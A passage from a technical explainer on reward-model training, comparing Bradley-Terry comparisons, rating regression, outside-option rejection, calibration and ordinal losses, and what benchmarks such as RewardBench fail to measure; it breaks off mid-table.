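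Pan and colleagues also found that training on the chosen responses alone reached a win rate of 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for a form of DPO that took its rejected responses from the current policy. Most of the improvement in this setting apparently came from imitating good responses, which requires someone to find them but not to compare them with others.

Poor pairs can still be useful. Training on pairs made from the two worst *UltraFeedback* responses roughly doubled the win rate, from the untrained model's 12.7%. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, similar pairs raised the win rate to 15.2% but lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 74.3 to 66.5. Pairs in which the chosen response was the best one lowered that score only to 72.3.

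Other research suggests that the gap matters more. *DCRM* (2025) proposes that the reward gap helps most when it accounts for much of the total difference between two responses, because the policy then has fewer irrelevant differences to learn. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that pairs with the largest gap worked best for a model that handles images and text. The advantage was small, with an overall score of 61.0 compared with 60.8 for random gaps and 60.0 for the smallest. Selecting for large gaps also tends to select better winning responses, which may explain some of that advantage.

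Selecting pairs by rating gap can also change other properties of the data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested minimum gaps from one to five points. Raising the minimum reduced the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and changed how often the winner came from a stronger teacher model, so the results can't show the effect of the gap alone.

Developers can use scores to remove some bad pairs before training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20% to 30% of pairs in popular DPO datasets, the rejected response scored at least as high as the chosen one. Any reward model that ranks responses to the same prompt well can help find these pairs. Pairs like the two unsafe dosage answers are harder to find, because the scores must reflect how good each answer is, not just which one is better.

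## Can a reward model tell that every candidate response is bad?

"A beats B" can be true of two excellent answers or two dangerous ones. A person can pick the better answer without knowing whether either is good enough to use, but many uses of a reward model require that knowledge. For example, a chatbot that has drafted several answers to a dosage question may need to withhold all of them and refer the user to a pharmacist.

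A reward model trained on comparisons may still give bad answers low scores, but the Bradley-Terry loss never checks this, because prompt offsets cancel.

### The least bad answer

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. It uses only the order of the responses, so a prompt offset doesn't affect the choice, but it returns a response even when all n are bad. If 5% of a language model's answers to a prompt are acceptable, eight independent samples contain no acceptable answer 66% of the time, and 32 samples contain none 19% of the time. In those cases, best-of-n sampling returns a bad answer even if the reward model ranks the samples perfectly.

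Filters, stopping rules and pass-or-fail judges need a threshold, so an offset can do more damage there. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the reward model gives the shifted scores from the earlier example, with 12 and 11 for the unsafe dosage answers and 1 and 0 for the good recipes. A filter would keep both dosage answers and discard both recipes. A rule that samples until a response passes would accept the first dosage answer, and for the recipe prompt it would keep rejecting good recipes.

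Rho and Lee (2025) argue in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that when acceptable responses are rare, drawing more samples makes it more likely that a bad response gets the highest score and passes the reward model's threshold for acceptable responses. If every response to a prompt is bad and the reward model mistakenly passes 5% of them, with independent errors, the chance of returning a bad response as acceptable is 5% with one sample, 34% with eight and 81% with 32. When some possible responses are good, the risk can fall again once the sample is large enough to include them.

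### Rejections that never reach the training data

Raters often notice that both responses are bad, but pairwise comparisons usually give them no way to record this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators could choose "Neither response is valid".

The guidelines reserved this option for egregious problems, such as when both responses are incorrect or don't follow the instructions. In one example, the prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. The responses say 8pm and 10pm, but the right answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. If both responses had faults but no critical error, annotators still had to choose a winner.

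Wang and colleagues then excluded the "neither" labels from the preference data. Fewer than 10% of tasks ended up with under three usable annotations because annotators had skipped the task or rejected both responses. That figure doesn't measure how often annotators rejected both responses, because a task with five annotators could lose two and still have three left. If one annotator rejected both responses and three others slightly preferred A, the pair would enter the dataset as an ordinary win for A.

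The exclusion made sense for training a Bradley-Terry model, which cannot use such a label. The annotators had also rated each response from 0 to 4, so the original dataset should still show that many of these responses were poor.

### Adding a choice to reject everything

Rho and Lee's reward model learns from rejections as well as preferences. A rater sees one or more responses and either picks the best or rejects them all by choosing the *outside option*. The method comes from economics, where models of consumer choice often include the option of buying nothing.

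The model gives the outside option a reward of 0. If the responses have rewards R₁ to R_J, the probability that a rater chooses response i is

exp( Rᵢ ) / ( 1 + exp( R₁ ) + … + exp( R_J ) )

and the probability that the rater rejects everything is

1 / ( 1 + exp( R₁ ) + … + exp( R_J ) )

The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), the term for the outside option. Without it, the first formula would be the Bradley-Terry model when there are two responses. The table gives the probabilities for two pairs of responses with the same gap in reward.

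| Prompt | Rewards (A, B) | Rater picks A | Rater picks B | Rater rejects both | A's share of the picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosage | −1, −2 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Recipe | 3, 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.73 |

A Bradley-Terry model uses only the last column, so it can't distinguish the pairs. Once the data include rejections, adding 4 to both dosage rewards lowers the predicted rejection rate from 67% to 4%, which would be a poor fit if raters usually rejected the pair. The rejections therefore determine the additive constant that comparisons alone can't. When a rater sees only one response, the formula reduces to σ(R), the probability that the rater accepts it, so a rater is more likely than not to accept a response with a positive reward.

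Developers have to preserve the proportion of rejections when they train this model. Suppose raters reject 10% of pairs, and a developer repeats those examples until they make up half of the training data. The odds of rejection rise from 1:9 to 1:1, which lowers every fitted reward by log 9, or about 2.2. The ranking of responses to each prompt stays the same, but a response that would have had a reward of 1 now gets −1.2 and fails.

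The formula is also less accurate when responses are similar. If one unsafe answer has a reward of −1, the model predicts that raters will reject it 73% of the time. If they see ten copies of that answer, the predicted rate of rejecting them all falls to 21%, although ten copies are no safer than one. Rho and Lee acknowledge that the formula treats responses as unrelated alternatives and call this tolerable for their setting. This assumption is less accurate when the candidates come from the same language model and share the same mistake.

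### Acceptable for this prompt

A reward of 0 is the point where a response becomes acceptable for its prompt. Rho and Lee write the reward as the response's underlying value minus a threshold C(x), which can be high for a factual question and low for a creative one. They learn this difference without estimating C(x) separately.

Suppose raters require a quality of 4 for dosage answers but only 2 for recipes. If a dosage answer and a recipe both have a quality of 3, the dosage answer would get a reward of −1 and the recipe a reward of 1. These rewards are useful for deciding which to show a user, but equal rewards don't imply equal quality. An accurate outside-option model would be calibrated in absolute terms for acceptability but not for quality.

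The outside option recovers an absolute standard, but it also brings back some of the rater differences that comparisons remove. A rater whose standard is one point lower would see the dosage rewards as 0 and −1. That rater would prefer A just as often but reject the pair 42% of the time instead of 67%. If lenient raters handle most of the dosage prompts, the model may learn to score unsafe answers as acceptable.

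### Testing the outside option

To test their approach, Rho and Lee trained a small language model (270 million parameters) to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. They then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and generated two continuations of each.

A sentiment classifier stood in for the human rater. It scored each of the two continuations from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant the continuation was acceptable. The outside option scored 0. The researchers added random noise to all three scores and recorded the option with the highest result as the rater's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

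The reward model passed 104 unacceptable continuations with one sample per prompt and 210 with best-of-32 sampling, although the average quality of the selected continuations improved. The increase fits the argument that larger samples exploit the model's errors. But the highest-scoring of 32 samples is also more likely to pass than a single sample, so some of the increase is probably because more continuations passed overall.

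The next experiment used a stricter stopping rule. The system drew 16 samples, stopped if the best one exceeded a threshold, and otherwise drew another 16 and applied a higher threshold. If the best of all 32 still fell short, it could decline to answer.

They set the thresholds using difficult prompts, on which the reward model accepted significantly fewer than 5% of 150 responses. If F(r) is the share of responses to those prompts with a reward of r or less, the threshold τ for N samples satisfies

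F(τ)^N = F(0)

Raising the threshold when drawing N samples can keep the chance that at least one passes equal to the original chance for a single sample. For example, if 96% of responses score below the original threshold of 0, then with 16 samples the new threshold has to exceed about 99.7% of the rewards. The calculation uses the reward model's scores to identify difficult prompts, so it can miss a prompt where the reward model gives passing scores to many bad responses.

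| Method | Bad responses passed | Good responses withheld | Share of passed responses that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold of 0 | 210 | 74 | 88.0% |
| Two batches of 16, raised thresholds | 63 | 548 | 94.3% |
| Two batches of 16, threshold of 0 | 225 | 73 | 87.0% |

Raising the thresholds prevented 70% of the false passes, but it withheld 474 more good responses to stop 147 bad ones. That trade may be reasonable for medical advice but not for film reviews. Keeping the threshold at 0 made sampling about 22% faster because the system often stopped after the first batch, but it let through slightly more bad responses than best-of-32. The paper reports testing 1,000 prompts, but the outcomes for each method add up to 2,000.

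The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a useful threshold from simulated rejections. It doesn't show how much better this works than thresholding an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because the researchers didn't train one. The simulated rater also applied the same threshold to every prompt, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part of the problem, which is learning standards that differ between dosage questions and recipes.

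### Labelling broad levels of quality

Another approach keeps the comparisons and adds a rough quality label to each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 9. These probabilities come from those a language model gives to the digits, and the reward is the average rating.

The basic version trains only on comparisons. It maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the winner is higher than one drawn for the loser:

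P( A beats B ) = Σₛ P( rating of A = s ) · P( rating of B < s )

Fixing the ends of a rating scale doesn't by itself determine how high or low the scores should be. A model that puts all its probability on scores of 2 and 1 for the dosage answers has the same loss as one that puts it all on 9 and 8, because both rank A above B. Sensible score levels have to come from the language model's existing associations with the numbers, or from patterns it learns across prompts.

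The second version adds labels of bad, normal or good, which correspond to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. If both dosage answers are labeled "bad", the training objective counts only combinations in which both ratings are between 1 and 3 and A's is higher. Ratings of 2 and 1 would count, but 9 and 8 would not. When the two labels differ, the method counts a wider range of combinations so that training keeps pushing the winner's rating up and the loser's down.

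These labels are absolute ratings on a three-point scale, so the method restores some of the information that the conversion discarded. Not every pair needs labels, so it takes less labeling than rating everything. For general prompts, the researchers used rough AI labels with simple manual corrections, and the results were uneven. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a benchmark of correct answers rose from 66.1% to 67.3%, but its score on RewardBench, an older test of response pairs, fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. The researchers suspect that noisy labels were the cause.

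To test absolute judgment, experts picked 100 good responses and 100 bad ones, and the researchers scored them with a Bradley-Terry model and both versions of the new model. The basic version generally scored the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below 5, even though it had trained only on comparisons. Quality labels moved the scores of the good responses towards 7–9 and those of the bad ones towards 1–3.

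This is encouraging but weak evidence. The sets are small, and experts chose the responses because they were clearly good or clearly bad, which leaves out the borderline cases where a threshold is hardest to set. The study reports score distributions but no error rates. Narrower ranges also don't prove better judgment, since the labels trained the model to use those ranges. A fairer comparison with the Bradley-Terry model would find the best single threshold for each model on one set of prompts and count the resulting errors on another.

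The researchers also measured calibration on RewardBench by grouping the ratings into the three levels and checking them against verified labels. The error was 10.6% for the basic version and 5.2% after training on quality labels. They don't report the Bradley-Terry model's error.

A larger test used 500 role-playing questions with five to ten responses each. About 69% of the responses were bad, judging by the results for random selection. The table compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixture of role-playing and general data.

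| Training method | Top response was good | Top response was at least normal |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 51.2% | 54.3% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| Probabilities over ratings, comparisons only | 54.1% | 56.1% |
| Probabilities over ratings, with quality labels | 55.8% | 59.3% |

Even the best method returned a bad response for about 41% of the questions. Some of those questions may have had no better response to choose. The test doesn't measure whether the model could recognise such cases, because the result depends only on which response to each question scores highest.

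### Calibrating the scores after training

A developer who already has a reward model may prefer to repair its scores. The usual method collects some responses, has people label each as acceptable or not, and fits a formula such as

P( acceptable ) = σ( a · r + b )

where r is the reward and a and b are two numbers chosen to match the labels. This is called *Platt scaling*.

With accurate probabilities, setting the threshold is simple. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard rule, which is to accept a response when its probability of being acceptable is at least

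cost of a false acceptance / ( cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection )

If showing an unsafe dosage answer is nine times as bad as withholding a safe one, the threshold is a 90% probability that the answer is safe. The developer can change this threshold later without retraining the model. Gans also warns that no threshold can restore a distinction that training has removed from the scores. He is writing about losses that weight some errors more than others, but the same limit applies to prompt levels.

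The earlier shifted rewards show why. Suppose that responses with ratings of 4 or 5 are acceptable, and group the eight responses by their shifted reward:

| Shifted reward | Responses with that reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 11 | both dosage answers | 0 of 2 |
| 5 | working code fix, both summaries | 1 of 3 |
| 1 | first recipe, broken code fix | 1 of 2 |
| 0 | second recipe | 1 of 1 |

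A map that uses only the reward has to treat the first recipe and the broken code fix identically. It could give both a 50% chance of being acceptable, which would be correct on average but wrong for each prompt. More labels would make the 50% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't separate the two responses. That requires information about the prompt, such as a labelled response to the same prompt. A developer can collect this information for a fixed dataset, but not for every new question a user asks.

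Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tried this repair on a released reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. They tested it on single answers, each either correct or incorrect, to problems in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. When they applied σ directly to the model's rewards, the average predicted chance of being correct was 90%, but only 47% of the answers were correct. This overestimate is unsurprising, because Bradley-Terry training gives σ a meaning only for the difference between two rewards.

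Fitting the two numbers on 100 labels reduced the calibration error from 0.455 to 0.073. A low calibration error doesn't show that a model can tell good answers from bad, because a model that gave every answer a 47% chance would have an error of zero. The researchers recognise this, so they also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Always predicting 47% would score about 0.249, and the reward model scored 0.217 after the fitting.

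The repaired model still often scored incorrect answers above correct ones. A randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Platt scaling can't improve this figure when a is positive, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's own model, which predicts whether a response is correct, reached 81% on the same measure and a Brier score of 0.184. But the ordinary reward model was better at choosing between responses to the same prompt, with accuracies of 95.1% against 89.1% on RM-Bench and 89.4% against 85.2% on RewardBench 2.

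Missing prompt levels would produce this pattern, but so would other weaknesses. The ordinary model may be worse at recognising correct answers, and it scored lower on JudgeBench (74.4% against 78.0%), where the task is also to choose between two answers. It is also much smaller, and the researchers were testing their own company's product. To isolate the effect of prompt levels, they would have to compare how well each model separates correct from incorrect answers within a prompt and across prompts.

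Their other results show how a single map can fail on new kinds of prompts, even for models that judge correctness directly. They fitted a map on mathematics answers and applied it to four other subjects. The map reduced their own model's calibration error in all four, but increased the error in all four for another judge built on the same language model, from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction-following. On difficult mathematics problems, their own model predicted an average success rate of 28%, but the true rate was 17%. Fitting separate maps for different kinds of prompts can reduce such errors. Fitting one on 100 labelled coding answers lowered their model's error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. But separate maps can't remove offsets that vary between prompts of the same kind.

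### What current benchmarks measure

Most reward-model benchmarks can't detect this problem because they test within-prompt accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Thies and colleagues used, has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, one of the four responses is always correct, so a reward model never has to recognise that all four are bad.

The sixth category, Ties, comes closer to testing how scores relate to quality. Each of its 102 prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, has several correct answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. If "red" gets 5, "green" gets 4.5 and "brown" gets 1, the spread is 0.5 and the gap is 3.5, so the model passes both tests.

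Ties therefore tests whether a model exaggerates differences between equally good answers, which within-prompt accuracy doesn't measure. It can't detect a prompt offset, because the offset cancels in both the spread and the gap. Preference strength also varies among models that are good at choosing winners. In Malik and colleagues' results, the reward model with the highest overall score (84.1) scored 81.2 on Ties, while another with an overall score of 80.5 scored 90.6.

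Some of the judges in those results did give absolute ratings. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each general-purpose language model, one asking it to pick the best of four responses and the other to rate each response separately, and reported whichever worked better. But the benchmark used the ratings only to compare responses to the same prompt. It contains no set of four wrong answers, so it could not detect a judge that would rate such a set 9, 8, 8 and 8.

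Later studies may leave out even the Ties category. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it because its judges have to choose a single best response. The remaining 1,763 prompts test only that choice. Agnihotri and Kapoor's test of single answers is closer to absolute judgment, but it covers only correctness and doesn't include the decision to reject a whole set.

Researchers could build a more direct test by removing the correct response from half of the prompts in RewardBench 2's other five categories. They would then measure how well a single score threshold, applied to all prompts, identifies the sets that still contain a correct response. Adding a different large, random constant to each prompt's scores would not change a model's current results in those categories, but it would reduce the model's performance on this test to roughly chance.

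## Which training methods keep the rating scale while cancelling rater differences?

Converting ratings into comparisons cancels rater offsets but removes prompt levels and usually preference strength. To avoid that loss, developers can keep the ratings and correct for the offsets, or keep the comparisons and add back some of the missing information.

### Estimating each rater's offset

A developer who knows which rater gave each rating can estimate the offsets by adding one number per rater to the regression loss:

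( r(x, y) + bₖ − rating )²

Here bₖ is the estimated offset of rater k, learned jointly with the reward model. After training, the developer drops bₖ and uses only r(x, y). The offsets need a common zero, because adding a point to every reward and subtracting a point from every bₖ leaves the loss unchanged. One solution is to fix a trusted rater's offset at zero.

In the running example, the second rater has the same opinions as the first but scores one point lower wherever the scale allows. If both raters score all eight responses, the first rater's average is 3 and the second rater's is 2.25. The estimated offset is therefore −0.75 instead of −1, because the second rater couldn't score the worse dosage answer or the broken code fix below 1, the bottom of the scale.

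Adding 0.75 to the second rater's scores gives the recipes 4.75 and 3.75, which are close to the first rater's 5 and 4. But it gives both dosage answers 1.75, although the first rater gave them 2 and 1. A regression that treats a 1 as "1 or lower" would estimate the offset correctly, because the second rater's five scores above 1 are all exactly one point below the first rater's. It still couldn't recover the order of the dosage answers from the second rater's scores.

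The method must also distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to receive poor responses. Suppose the first rater scores only the dosage and code prompts, and the second scores only the recipe and summary prompts. Their averages are 2.25 and 2.75, so the second rater looks half a point more generous despite being stricter.

Developers can avoid this mistake by having more than one rater score some of the responses. Two raters who share no responses can still be compared through a third who shares some with each. Alternatively, developers can assign prompts to raters at random. Over many prompts, each rater then scores responses of about the same average quality, so differences between raters' average scores mostly reflect their offsets. With only four prompts, random assignment could easily produce the misleading split above.

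If each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of one point, and two raters rate the same n responses, the estimated difference between their offsets has a standard error of about 1.41/√n. That is 0.5 points for eight responses and 0.14 for 100. The *HelpSteer2* annotators gave at least 64,000 helpfulness ratings, or about 64 each if the work was evenly spread, which would put the error near 0.2 points. Estimates for annotators who rated only a few responses would be much less reliable, and a penalty on large values of bₖ would pull them towards zero.

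Converting ratings to comparisons avoids this problem even for someone who rates a single pair. It also handles raters whose severity changes from prompt to prompt, which a single bₖ can't. A developer can add a slope for each rater to correct for stretched scales, but estimating the slope takes still more ratings.

### Restoring preference strength

Write m for the strength of a preference in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Wang and colleagues tested two ways of adding it to the Bradley-Terry loss:

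margin loss: −log σ( r(A) − r(B) − m )

scaled loss: −m · log σ( r(A) − r(B) )

The margin loss, which the developers of the language model Llama 2 introduced, requires a wider gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a pair m times in the training data. Their values differ most when the model underestimates a strong preference or gets it backwards:

| Gap in reward | Strength of preference | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
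|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (slightly better) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3 (much better) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | 3 (much better) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss has a high value in the middle row, but it still pushes that pair's gap wider in the right direction. Wang and colleagues worry that the high value could move the model away from a correct prediction, but any such harm would have to come through the loss's effect on other pairs.

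Neither the scaled loss nor the margin loss determines how large the gap should be, because both keep falling as the gap grows. With the earlier penalty of 0.1 times the squared gap, the plain loss gives a gap of 1.2 after any single win. The scaled loss gives 1.2 for "slightly better" and 1.9 for "much better", and the margin loss gives 1.7 and 2.8. These two losses would therefore give the working code fix a larger gap than the better dosage answer, but the size of the gap depends on the penalty.

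Another method, *soft labels*, turns each preference strength into a target win probability. For a target of 95%, for example, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 2.94. A tie can have a target of 50%, which gives a gap of 0. The developer still has to choose the probabilities.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers pick all of these margins, weights and probabilities by hand. Their model learns a set of thresholds that divide the possible reward gaps into seven labels, from "B is much better" through "about equal" to "A is much better". The probability of a label is

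σ( upper threshold − gap ) − σ( lower threshold − gap )

where the gap is r(A) − r(B). Suppose the thresholds are at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A gap of 1 then gives a 20% chance of "about equal" and a 12% chance of "A is much better". With a gap of 4, those chances are 2% and 73%. If a rater says that A is slightly better, the best-fitting gap is 1, halfway between the thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5. Even a single label can therefore imply a definite gap, unlike a single win under the plain loss.

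The thresholds can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in the right interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further, so they penalise large thresholds. This gives all prompts the same unit of preference strength, provided that raters mean the same thing by "much better" on every prompt.

They compared their model with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, using three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The main version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had the best overall score in seven of the 12 combinations. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on *HelpSteer2*, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the margin loss. On the Zephyr model, it scored 76.8%, compared with 80.7% for soft labels.

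These benchmarks measure only which response wins. In a more direct test of preference strength, the joint model predicted the exact label for 29.7% of 448 held-out pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. When the researchers instead fitted thresholds to reward models that had already been trained, the best result within one level was 48.7%. But about 55% of the preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference* are ties or slight preferences, so always guessing "about equal" would probably beat 48.7%. The joint model clearly learned something about preference strength, but the models with thresholds added after training were a weak baseline.

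Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the model's errors on RewardBench were 87% smaller on average than those of a plain Bradley-Terry model. They measured error size in units of reward, which can differ between models. Dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would shrink its average error by 90% without changing any of its choices. The fall in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, is better evidence of improvement.

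Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, also found that graded labels improved reward models, on data both similar to and different from the training data. Including a certain proportion of tied pairs helped too, which is a reason to keep ties during conversion.

Graded labels bring back one kind of rater difference. Some raters choose "much better" often and others almost never, and thresholds shared by all raters don't correct for this. *ResponseRank* handles the problem by comparing preference strengths only within a group, such as one annotator's choices. Kaufmann and colleagues sort each group's comparisons from strongest to weakest and train the reward model so that its reward gaps follow that order.

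Suppose one rater prefers code fix A strongly and dosage answer A weakly. If the reward gaps are g₁ for the code and g₂ for the dosage, the method maximises

exp( g₁ ) / ( exp( g₁ ) + exp( g₂ ) + 1 ) × exp( g₂ ) / ( exp( g₂ ) + 1 )

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, which keeps the preferred response scoring higher in both comparisons. Gaps of 4 and 1 give a probability of 0.68, while gaps of 1 and 1 give 0.31. A developer could sort the comparisons by difference in ratings. A rater who doubled every score would produce the same order, so the method would cancel differences in how widely raters spread their scores, as well as the offset.

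In simulations where groups differed in how quickly they responded, *ResponseRank* matched the performance of the plain Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data. The response times were artificial, so these results show that the method can cancel differences between groups, but not how well real response times measure preference strength.

None of these methods restores the prompt level, because they all depend on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Willingness-to-pay labels have the same limitation.

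### Restoring prompt levels

The simplest way to learn prompt levels is to train on the ratings with a regression loss, preferably with a term for each rater. However, regression assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by using ordinal regression on single responses. Its labels come from conversations between people and chatbots, in which a language model classified how each user reacted to the previous response. The labels are 1 (explicit rejection), 2 (correcting an error), 3 (positive engagement) and 4 (explicit satisfaction).

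The reward model estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is one plus their sum. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Each probability concerns a single response, whereas Afsharrad and colleagues apply their thresholds to the gap between two responses, so the labels here do provide information about prompt levels.

Peng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below most of the conventional reward models they compared it with. But it scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the best of the others scored 62.8%. They also report that, across different conversations, its scores better separated responses that users received well from those received badly. This comparison comes closer to testing prompt levels, although the model had an advantage because it trained on the same kind of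 feedback.

The method doesn't cancel rater differences, because each user is a different rater. One person may thank the chatbot for an ordinary answer, while another writes back only to complain. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues left most of the cases without clear feedback out of the final set of 186,000 examples, so the scores describe responses that users reacted to.

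Collecting feedback from many users can average out some of these differences. With the same amount of data, models trained on feedback from ten times as many users performed better. Averaging doesn't remove biases that users share, such as the tendency of many users to react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. The researchers corrected 572 labels affected by this bias. With the correction, a smaller version of their model preferred the refusal in 90.4% of the cases where it should have, compared with 28.5% without it.

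Comparing responses to different prompts can both restore relative prompt levels and cancel rater offsets. Sun and colleagues proposed collecting such comparisons, but a developer can also compute them from one rater's existing scores. The first rater gave recipe B a 4 and dosage answer A a 2, so recipe B wins. A rater who scores everything one point lower would usually produce the same result. The eight ratings in the running example give 22 comparisons between prompts and three within prompts.

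These comparisons work only if each rater applies the same standard to different prompts. Raters also need to score some of the same prompts or receive prompts at random, because results from raters who score entirely different prompts are unconnected. Even when the results are connected, comparisons can't determine the scale's zero, and the best response overall may still be unacceptable. An outside option, which lets raters reject every response, can supply a standard for what is acceptable.

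The other way to set the level of the scores is to add some ratings as *anchors*. Suppose a reward model has learned from comparisons that dosage answer A is one point better than answer B. If a rater gives A a 2, B should get a 1. In their study of Chinese paintings, Zhao and colleagues used ratings to anchor scores on the 1-to-5 scale. The error was 0.157 with anchors and 0.282 without.

Anchoring is easier for the paintings than for responses to separate prompts. Raters can compare any two paintings in a category, so a few anchors can set the level for all of them. If people compared responses only within prompts, each prompt would need at least one anchor, unless the reward model could infer the missing levels. Each anchor includes its rater's offset, which shifts every response to that prompt. Using several raters or correcting for each rater's offset would reduce this error.

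### Regression against Bradley-Terry

Wang and colleagues' 2024 study compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same set of prompts and responses. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on either helpfulness ratings or direct preferences. They also tried starting the Bradley-Terry training from the finished regression model. These are the results on RewardBench:

| Loss | Started from the language model | Started from the regression model |
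|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | not applicable |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss did about equally well, and only scaled training improved on the regression model it started from. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the training uses all the information in it. But the differences are small, and a score of about 93% on RewardBench has a standard error of roughly half a point. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, which probably inflated all the results slightly.

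Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues found a much larger difference in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). They trained reward models from 40 smaller language models on the same two datasets. Regression scored higher for 37 of them, averaging 75.6% on RewardBench against 62.6% for plain Bradley-Terry. They suggest that regression depends less on the quality of the starting model, because the gap was smaller for some of the strongest ones.

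Some of that gap probably comes from the amount of training. The regression models trained twice on about 20,000 rated responses, for about 630 steps, while the Bradley-Terry models trained once on fewer than 7,000 pairs, for about 106 steps. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.7% with Ahrabian and colleagues' Bradley-Terry training, but Afsharrad and colleagues reached 80.2% with the margin loss and eight passes through the data. Ahrabian and colleagues also report that Bradley-Terry training was unstable and prone to overfitting, so more training might not have helped every model.

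The regression models also had the advantage of using some comparison data in addition to ratings. Each model predicted five qualities, and the researchers chose how to combine them by testing which weights best matched a separate set of direct preferences.

Both studies compare ratings with separately collected preferences, so they don't isolate the loss from converting ratings into comparisons. RewardBench also measures only how well a model orders responses to the same prompt. A regression model might predict the average rating of each prompt's responses much better than a Bradley-Terry model does without scoring any higher for it on this benchmark.

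Wang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing conversion. Starting from the regression model, which had scored 93.0, they trained one reward model on direct preferences and another on comparisons computed from the original ratings. The first scored 93.7 and the second 92.9. The converted ratings did not improve the score, which is unsurprising because the model had already trained on the ratings themselves.

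The direct preferences also worked better than the converted ratings for DPO. Training on them gave a win rate of 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.6% for the converted ratings and 38.1% before training. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 52.8, 47.7 and 55.7 respectively, so neither dataset improved on the starting model.

Differences in data cleaning may explain part of the advantage. For the direct preferences, Wang and colleagues had removed the 10% of tasks with the most disagreement. When they put those tasks back, the reward model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, a larger difference than that between direct and converted preferences.

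### Combining ratings and comparisons

Wang and colleagues got their most accurate reward model by training first with regression and then with Bradley-Terry, but this didn't preserve the rating scale. The regression model's scores usually stayed between 0 and 4. After scaled Bradley-Terry training and a further step that exaggerated the resulting changes, rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. The second stage of training didn't constrain the overall level of rewards for each prompt.

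A developer can keep them in place by training on both kinds of data at once. A simple combined loss is

( r(A) − rating(A) )² + ( r(B) − rating(B) )² − log σ( r(A) − r(B) )

For the dosage answers, rated 2 and 1, the best rewards are about 2.11 and 0.89. The comparison widens the gap slightly but leaves the average at 1.5. If a rater gave both summaries a 3 but preferred A when asked to choose, the best rewards are about 3.2 and 2.8. The comparison separates the summaries but leaves their average at 3. To correct for rater differences, the developer can first subtract each rater's estimated offset from the ratings.

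The same idea can work for a *generative judge*, a language model that writes out its evaluation. The judge could give each response an absolute score and then rank the two responses. Training could reward it for three things:

- **Order:** the ranking matches a known preference.
- **Calibration:** the scores are close to known ratings.
- **Consistency:** the response with the higher score also ranks higher.

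If the judge gave the unsafe dosage answers 5 and 4 and ranked A first, it would earn the full rewards for order and consistency. Only the calibration reward would favour scores of 2 and 1. If it gave them 2 and 1 but ranked B first, it would lose the rewards for order and consistency. The judge would still learn any offset in the known ratings through the calibration reward, so developers would need to correct those ratings first. They should also let the judge use decimals, because otherwise it couldn't rank two summaries that both deserve a 3 without losing one of the rewards.

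The table compares the main methods. Those that keep prompt levels all depend on some standard that stays the same across prompts.

| Method | What it needs | What it keeps | What it loses or fails to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
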